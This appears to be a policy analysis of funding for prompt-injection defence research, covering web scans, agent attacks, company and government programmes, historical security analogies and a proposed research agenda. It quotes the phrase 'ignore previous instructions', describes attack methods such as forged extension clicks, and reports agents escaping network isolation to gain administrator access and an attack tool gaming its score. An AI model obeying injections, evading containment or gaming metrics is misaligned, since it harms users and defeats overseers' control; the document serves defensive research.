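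This matters only if there are substantial losses, and so far the known losses are small. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses mentioned earlier. The scan found 12,075 injections, most of which weren't attempts at theft. Website operators had written 80.6% of the injections, often to deter programs that collect pages for AI companies. Two smaller sources brought the total to 15,387, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to detect AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

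Few of these injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize injected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The 32% rise in malicious injections mentioned earlier comes from a Google post from April 2026. The post gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files, but most injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint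 also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggested to its researchers that someone was distributing tools.

Both scans probably missed some attacks. They started by searching for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed an injection written as a routine business request, and neither covered private email. But the limited evidence from elsewhere is consistent with their findings. Prompt injection wouldn't have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. Schulhoff wrote that there had been no "really damaging instances", and SC Media said some months later that the best-known examples were still research demonstrations.

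The attacks announced in July 2026 were also demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes successful attacks on agents by four research teams within about ten days. One team, Manifold Security, showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Anthropic could fix this by adding the check, so the flaw is a poor argument for funding research on how models separate instructions from data.

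Low losses so far could mean that companies are spending about the right amount, or that attackers haven't caught up. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. Fundamental research takes time, so a company that waits for large losses before funding it may get the results too late. The argument that this research is under-funded therefore depends more on a forecast than on past harm.

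### Research that competitors can use

Suppose a new architecture would cost $50 million to develop and save users of all agents a total of $200 million. A developer with 10% of the market could charge its customers at most $20 million for it, so it wouldn't fund the research, even though the total savings would exceed the cost by $150 million. A developer with 30% of the market could recover up to $60 million and might go ahead. Under-funding is therefore less serious with a few very large companies than it would be with many small ones.

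Large companies do pay for defences that anyone can copy. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped design CaMeL and published how it works. SC Media attributes the paper on six design patterns to IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI released the tasks it used to train models on the instruction hierarchy. Damianakis and Psounis describe Meta-SecAlign as an open-weights model, which anyone can download. Publishing this work can attract good researchers and reassure customers, which may repay some of the cost.

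These examples show that companies fund some shared solutions, so the third premise is too strong if it means that they won't fund any. But they may still fund too few. Source labels and attention gates, for example, still need testing in a large model trained with them from the start, and only a few companies could afford to train one.

### Patches, filters and restrictions

Anderson also explained why software companies often release a product first and secure it later. The early leader in a market attracts users and the businesses that build on its product, who may then find it expensive to switch. A company that spends an extra year on security could lose the market to one that doesn't.

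Developers of agents appear to be under similar pressure. Schulhoff says researchers reported a prompt injection flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. The company twice said it had patched the flaw, and both times the researchers found that it still worked. He thinks such flaws can't be patched without removing much of what the browser does. The attack on Copilot for Word left Microsoft with a similar choice between fixing individual attacks and restricting a popular feature.

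Quick fixes can be a good use of money. The steady improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have come mostly from repeated training and testing, and a company can apply the results to its next release. But this progress also makes it harder to justify research that might take years and produce nothing a customer would notice.

Restrictions more obviously reduce an agent's commercial value, since an agent limited by a system such as CaMeL completes fewer tasks. SC Media says pilot projects fail when companies restrict their agents too heavily, though it gives no figures. Many programs for running agents include a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach, but SC Media says most have it off by default. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is also optional.

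The commercial cost of CaMeL explains slow adoption better than it explains a lack of research. If restrictions drive customers away, companies have a strong reason to fund a better defence that keeps agents useful, because the company that developed it could sell agents for work that customers now consider too risky.

### How much company research is fundamental

Developers have a strong interest in agents that people trust, because lost confidence would hurt them directly. In a request for information quoted by MeriTalk, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, warned that unaddressed security risks could "undermine consumer confidence".

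The companies therefore spend money on defence. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas, and Anthropic paid more than a thousand people to take part in its experiment on permission requests. Google runs several kinds of automated attack against its own systems. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one that adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make it more likely to succeed. Google also pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes that this isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, which suggests that the company expects to keep paying for defence.

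Most of this work finds attacks on a particular product so that the developer can block them or train against them. This protects users, but other developers learn little from it unless the company publishes its methods and results, which OpenAI did only in part for Atlas. VentureBeat points out that most of OpenAI's customers lack the access and computing power to run such attacks. Outside researchers largely lack both too, so they can't easily do this work in the company's place.

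Work on new architectures is closer to fundamental research, and so is CaMeL, because its guarantee covers emails that nobody has tested. But companies don't publish how they divide their budgets between this kind of research and protecting existing products. Schulhoff gives no figures either, but he says the leading developers are investing in capabilities over security "at the moment". He thinks this makes sense because an agent with limited capabilities can't cause much harm.

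He also believes the field badly needs research on defence but sees no promising direction for it. If he is right, the field is short of ideas, and more money might just produce more filters. He wrote this before Shilov and colleagues published their results on attention gates, which suggest that at least some directions are worth testing on larger models.

### What public bodies and foundations pay for

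The most direct claim that research is under-funded comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *AI Forge* (2026), it argues that some problems in AI lack an immediate commercial payoff and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored". But DARPA was describing national security needs in general, such as reliability in life-or-death situations, and introducing a programme to meet them, so the statement isn't independent evidence about prompt injection.

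DARPA runs the AI Forge programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science. It covers interpretability (understanding how models reach their decisions), control and adversarial robustness. One of its challenges is to build a sandbox whose limits on an agent's actions and information can be proved secure. DARPA is mainly concerned with agents that misbehave because of their own goals, but the same limits could contain an agent that is obeying an attacker. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest and abilities, so a lack of willing researchers is unlikely to be the obstacle.

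The largest relevant programme in Britain is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. The first round eventually awarded more than £27 million, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The money came from governments, companies and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and that a second round was due in the summer. The Institute says on its own page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

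The UK AI Security Institute also has two smaller schemes, described in its *Grants*. One of them totals £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

| Programme | Date | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | Announced at the 2024 Seoul summit | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each | Risks from AI in infrastructure and society |
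| Challenge Fund (UK) | March 2025 | £5 million in total, £50,000 to £200,000 per project | AI security, including attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Launched July 2025 | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects | Misaligned AI systems |
| AI Forge (US) | June 2026 | About $750,000 to $3 million per project, total undisclosed | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |

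None of these programmes is specifically for prompt injection. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for projects that reduce the risks from "misaligned AI systems", meaning systems that may attempt harmful actions themselves. An email assistant that forwards invoices on a stranger's instructions has a different problem, though some of the same controls would help. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* mentions a Systemic Safety Grants project, led by Adel Bibi, on the safety of operating-system agents, which are obvious targets for injection.

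Other grants include prompt injection as one topic among several. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project whose third strand covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and other hostile inputs. Another strand studies how well models cope with unfamiliar situations. CAISI named indirect prompt injection in the Federal Register in January 2026, but it was requesting information about agent security, not offering grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects supported through an industry body, on subjects from monitoring deceptive agents to detecting biological threats.

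Adding up these amounts would give a misleading figure for spending on prompt injection. Even the size of the broader programmes can be unclear. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, gives the funding range for individual projects and guesses that AI Forge might support 20 to 60 at a time. That would cost between $15 million and $180 million, and an unknown share would go to prompt injection.

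No public total appears to exist for spending on prompt injection research by companies, governments or foundations, so under-funding is an inference from incentives. Measuring it would require separating fundamental research from product security in company budgets, then estimating how much harm additional research would prevent. The harm prevented would be hard to estimate even if companies disclosed their budgets.

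### Liability, procurement and shared funding

If developers neglect security because other people bear the losses, the obvious remedy is to make developers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation if defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal files. It doesn't give companies a claim for their own losses, so a business whose confidential documents leaked through an assistant would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other law.

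Liability works best when it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, and with agents, who that is varies from case to case. The developer of Claude Code was best placed to stop the agent from running `ping` without approval. But a company that gives an agent access to every employee's mailbox when the agent needs only one is responsible for much of the resulting risk. Courts would also need to know which text caused the agent's action, and ordinary agent software doesn't record that.

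Large buyers could act sooner by changing their purchasing requirements. A government department could buy an agent only if independent testers had attacked it adaptively and the developer had disclosed the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. This would help most with the first premise, since smaller customers could use the same results. Griffin expects AI Forge's research to feed into CAISI's evaluations and standards, which could give buyers a common test to require.

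Lawsuits and stricter buyers may not lead developers to fund fundamental research, because it may be cheaper to remove tools or ask users for more confirmations. Shared funding deals more directly with free-riding by competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all support the Alignment Project, so none of them has to pay for work that the others get free. AI Forge expects the universities it funds to share their results with the other participants, preferably under open-source licences.

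## The case for a multi-year research programme

Shared funding would reduce free-riding, but funders would still need a reason to pay for prompt injection research over several years. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. No existing defence guarantees that a general-purpose agent will resist prompt injection.
2. Limits outside the model leave some valuable tasks either blocked or unsafe.
3. The missing research needs long experiments, some of which involve training a large model from the beginning.
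4. Funding should therefore span years, because annual grants and product deadlines are too short for this work.

### Who has made the case

Nobody appears to have published the full case for a multi-year research programme, but several people have made parts of it. Pant and colleagues come closest. They compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, which took engineers about three decades to contain, and call a full defence "a long-horizon engineering program". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes three "longer-term, fundamental topics" for research. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* repeats some of its wording on separating instructions from data, so the two papers may not be independent support. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list ten open problems, including instruction-data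 separation.

These agendas say what researchers should work on, but not how long it should take, what it would cost or when to give up.

Companies also expect the problem to last. OpenAI calls prompt injection a "long-term AI security challenge", but it could keep finding attacks and retraining its agent indefinitely without anyone learning how to separate instructions from data. Meta presented its Rule of Two as a limit to observe until research makes models reliable at detecting and refusing injections, which assumes that the research will eventually succeed.

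### How strong the premises are

The first premise is well supported, since even CaMeL's guarantee covers only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

Good evidence also supports the second premise. Narisetty and colleagues point out that no one has a principled account of which tasks can be secured when untrusted text has to lead to an action. Asking the user to approve each action brings back the weaknesses of human approval.

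The third premise is more speculative. Training a model with source labels from the beginning might work better than adding them later, but no one has shown that it does.

The programme also needn't start with a large model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, while training one with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 10,000 times as many. Researchers could test many designs on small models before paying for one large run. A single run may take only months, but the programme would take years, mainly because each stage depends on the results of the one before.

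### How engineers contained buffer overflows

Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but doesn't check the input's length. An attacker sends 100 bytes, and the extra ones overwrite the neighbouring memory. This can include the return address, which is the location where the processor continues after the current function. The attacker changes it to the location of code they sent in the input, and the processor runs that code.

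Pant and colleagues describe the defences that engineers developed and how attackers got around them:

| Defence | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary (StackGuard, 1998) | Places a secret value before the return address and stops the program if it changes | An attacker who can read the value can write it back |
| Non-executable memory (AMD processors, 2003) | Stops the processor from running code in memory that holds data | Attackers can reuse code already in the program |
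| Address randomisation | Loads code at unpredictable locations | A leak can reveal the locations |
| Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust | Prevent a program from writing outside the space it reserved | Much older software uses other languages |

The history supports the claim that a defence may need several layers, each useful despite its weaknesses. It gives less support to the idea that the research itself must take decades. Pant and colleagues date the first warning to 1972, 26 years before StackGuard. Non-executable memory came only five years after StackGuard, and Java had been available since 1995. Much of the delay came from the time the industry took to adopt known solutions and replace old code.

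Pant and colleagues also compare canaries and address randomisation with today's injection filters, but engineers can calculate how much protection randomisation gives. If code could be in any of 65,536 places, a blind guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. A filter's success rate on known attacks doesn't put a similar limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

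### How SQL injection declined

According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He gives no figures. He attributes the decline to better default settings and better methods, which developers adopted after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

The main technical solution was available long before the peak. Java's standard database library, for instance, has supported parameterised queries since 1997. SQL injection persisted because developers kept pasting user input into queries, and it declined as their tools made the safe method easier to use. This is an argument for funding adoption as well as research. David C draws a similar lesson, warning that companies could cause another wave of breaches by adding language models to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

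### Where the comparison fails

SQL injection had a known solution that developers were slow to adopt. Prompt injection has no equivalent solution for general agents, so we can't use the SQL injection timeline from 1998 to 2010 to predict how long it will take to develop one. Databases and processors also had clear rules for what counts as an instruction, and engineers only had to enforce them.

General agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find. Non-executable memory works because a program seldom needs to run a user's name as code, whereas a coding agent often needs to follow a README. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests control-flow integrity as a closer model for the missing defence. It restricts a running program to the jumps its design allows, so an attacker can't redirect it elsewhere. No one has equivalent rules for which new instructions an agent may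 follow.

Attackers may also succeed without crossing a boundary. When non-executable memory stopped them from running their own code, they learned to combine pieces of the program's existing code. Similarly, an attacker who can't give an agent new instructions may still supply a false address or amount for an action the agent was already going to take.

Past security problems give reason to look for a structural solution to prompt injection, but they do not show that one exists. Narisetty and colleagues list buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and mention old telephone networks, where callers could imitate the control tones because these travelled on the same line as speech. Telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. In all these cases, changing the structure of the system worked better than trying to recognise attacks. But these examples are all problems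 that engineers managed to fix or contain. Adversarial examples for image classifiers remain largely unsolved, and OpenAI gives this wider difficulty as its reason for calling prompt injection a "hard, open problem".

### Which questions come first

A programme would have to start by defining what it is trying to achieve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* asks four questions about separation:

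- What is a precise definition of separating instructions from data?
- Could anyone build a capable and affordable model that provably satisfies it?
- Do current definitions cover the ways prompt injection actually works?
- How could such an agent still accept new instructions when its task requires them?

The second question depends on the other three, because researchers can't prove that a model satisfies a definition they haven't agreed on. They could begin with the separation score of Zverev and colleagues, but it is an average, so a model with one exploitable weakness could still score almost perfectly.

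Natanzi and Tang propose a broader goal, a model that can use the information in untrusted content without letting that content change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. A usable definition would have to settle cases like the new bank account in the landlord's notice, or specify when the agent should ask.

Researchers could then test whether a model can learn the distinction. Natanzi and Tang suggest marking some regions of the input as non-executable, or building information about sources into the model's attention mechanism. They stress that the labels must change how the model behaves. They also want the labels to survive format conversion, so that an instruction hidden in an image doesn't gain authority when software turns the image into text.

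### Research that can start now

Two other parts of the agenda don't depend on a model that separates instructions from data. One is turning a user's request into a policy that ordinary software can enforce. For the request "don't share sensitive files with outsiders", the policy has to specify which files are sensitive and who counts as an outsider. Ideally, the policy would permit exactly what the user's words permit, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that no program can check this perfectly, because the words are ambiguous. It proposes research on defining the terms, on restricted forms of language that are easier to check, and on limiting how far a policy can depart from the request.

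The other part is tracking which inputs influenced an output. Because a model mixes all its inputs, every result carries every label after a few steps, and the labels no longer help. One proposed remedy is to remove an input and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If an agent has a 90% chance of sending a file when it has read a certain email and a 2% chance when it hasn't, the email clearly influenced the decision. But if two emails contained the same instruction, removing either one might leave the chance at 90%, and the test would miss both. Researchers would need to test combinations of inputs, which soon requires a lot of computation, or find a way to trace influence inside the model.

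Natanzi and Tang add that a malicious document might affect what an agent retrieves, then its summary, then its choice of tool, and finally a report that hides the evidence. Separate tests of the filter, model and tool rules could all miss this attack. Natanzi and Tang therefore want researchers to test combinations of defences, and to repeat the tests whenever a developer updates the model, adds a tool or changes the documents the agent can search.

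### Milestones and reasons to stop

Narisetty and colleagues come closest to setting a milestone. They propose testing a system-level defence against attackers who know exactly how it works, and also measuring completed tasks, running costs and requests for the user's approval. Their own test of Progent was only a small first step. If a defence keeps successful attacks close to zero under these conditions, there will be better reason for confidence in system-level defences. If it fails the way the 12 defences tested by Nasr and colleagues did, its earlier results were misleading.

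A funder could set similar tests for the rest of the programme:

| Stage | Needs | Sign of progress | Reason to stop or change direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define which instructions an agent may follow | Nothing | Independent judges apply the definition to hard cases and mostly agree | They keep disagreeing, or the definition relies on facts the system can't obtain |
| Train small models with source labels from the beginning | A definition | They resist adaptive attacks better than retrained models of the same size, with similar utility | Several designs show no advantage |
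| Train larger models and test them as agents | An advantage in small models | The advantage persists as models grow | It shrinks with size, or the agents can't do useful work |
| Improve policies and tracking outside the model | Can start now | Agents complete more tasks that need replanning, and adaptive attacks still fail | Each gain in utility lets in about as many attacks as before |

A failure at one stage needn't end the programme. If labels didn't help small models, funders could cancel the large training run and move the money to policies and tracking.

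This also weakens the argument for committing all the money at the start. Suppose the small experiments cost $5 million, the large ones $50 million, and there is a 20% chance that the small ones justify going ahead. If funders wait for the early results, the expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × 50 = $15 million, compared with $55 million if they run both stages regardless. Researchers would still need some assurance that the later money would be available if they met the milestone, or few would plan work that depends on it.

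### Would better models make the programme unnecessary?

Models have become much harder to attack, and if this continues, ordinary training might reduce the risk enough that most companies could reasonably accept it without a guarantee. This is a serious objection to a multi-year research programme, especially for agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

Lower attack success rates may encourage people to give agents more power. If an attack's success rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while the loss from each success becomes 20 times as large, the expected loss per attack doubles. Better models also help attackers. OpenAI built its automated attacker from its own leading models and expects it to become more capable as those models improve.

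*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives another reason not to rely on the model alone. A user's words can be ambiguous, so even a very capable model may misjudge what the user authorised. A written policy can also be wrong, but people can inspect it and software can enforce it every time.

The objection does suggest another reason to stop. If standard models withstood long adaptive attacks by independent testers, completed as many tasks as before and handled the README case correctly, there would be little reason to fund a new architecture.

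### Should the money go to containment instead?

Prompt injection has not been shown to be unsolvable. Model-level defences have repeatedly failed, but the existing impossibility arguments don't rule out a useful model that reliably separates instructions from data. Some people nonetheless conclude from these failures that the problem can't be solved and that all the money should go to limiting the damage. Natanzi and Tang reject both "model fatalism", the view that AI systems can never be secure because the model can't be perfect, and the hope that better training will be enough.

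Containment deserves a large share of the money because it can protect people now and its improvements are easier to keep. If a developer shortens the list of actions an agent may take, and the software enforces the list correctly, everything that was blocked before stays blocked. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one weakness and create another.

But containment needs long-term research too, including on turning requests into policies and tracking information. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows how hard containment can be to get right. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct connections to the internet but let them use a service for downloading software packages. The agents got this service to make other requests for them and used it to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.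 No outside attacker was directing them, so this wasn't prompt injection, but an injected agent could exploit the same kind of gap.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete controls rather than a basic limit on containment. That is plausible, but a capable agent needs to find only one gap that the engineers missed. Choosing containment would therefore affect what a programme studies more than how long it lasts.

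### What if architectures change first?

A five-year project could produce an excellent defence for a kind of model that no one uses any more. This is a real risk for attention gates, which don't work with some forms of linear attention, and for any project that spends most of its money on one large training run.

Other parts of the programme would stay useful even if model architectures changed. A definition of which instructions an agent may follow doesn't depend on how the model calculates its next token, and neither do adaptive tests, policies or controls on tools. Funders could therefore pay for these first, try source labels on several small designs, and choose an architecture for the large experiment as late as possible. But if they waited for architectures to settle, developers would choose the next design without knowing how it affects security.

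### Could AI systems do the research faster?

AI systems already do part of this work. OpenAI uses one to find attacks, and Shilov and colleagues used another to strengthen an attack on their own attention gates. This kind of task suits automation because a program can check whether each attempt worked.

Automation may help less with deciding what counts as success. An automated researcher told to maximise a separation score might exploit flaws in the score, as RL-Hammer did with its measure of variety, and find a model that scores well but still follows attackers' instructions. People would have to agree on a definition and check that the score measured it before they could safely leave the search to a machine.

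The work that can't be automated limits the total saving. If *H* is the time for that work, *A* is the time for the rest at today's speed, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the programme takes

*H* + *A*/*s*.

For a five-year programme with *H* = 2 and *A* = 3, doing the work in *A* ten times faster would reduce the total to 2.3 years. Even unlimited speed would leave the two years in *H*, unless AI also shortened the debates over definitions and the wait for large training runs. It might do both, so a funder shouldn't treat five years as fixed. Reviewing the milestones every few months would let researchers move to the next stage as soon as the results justified it.
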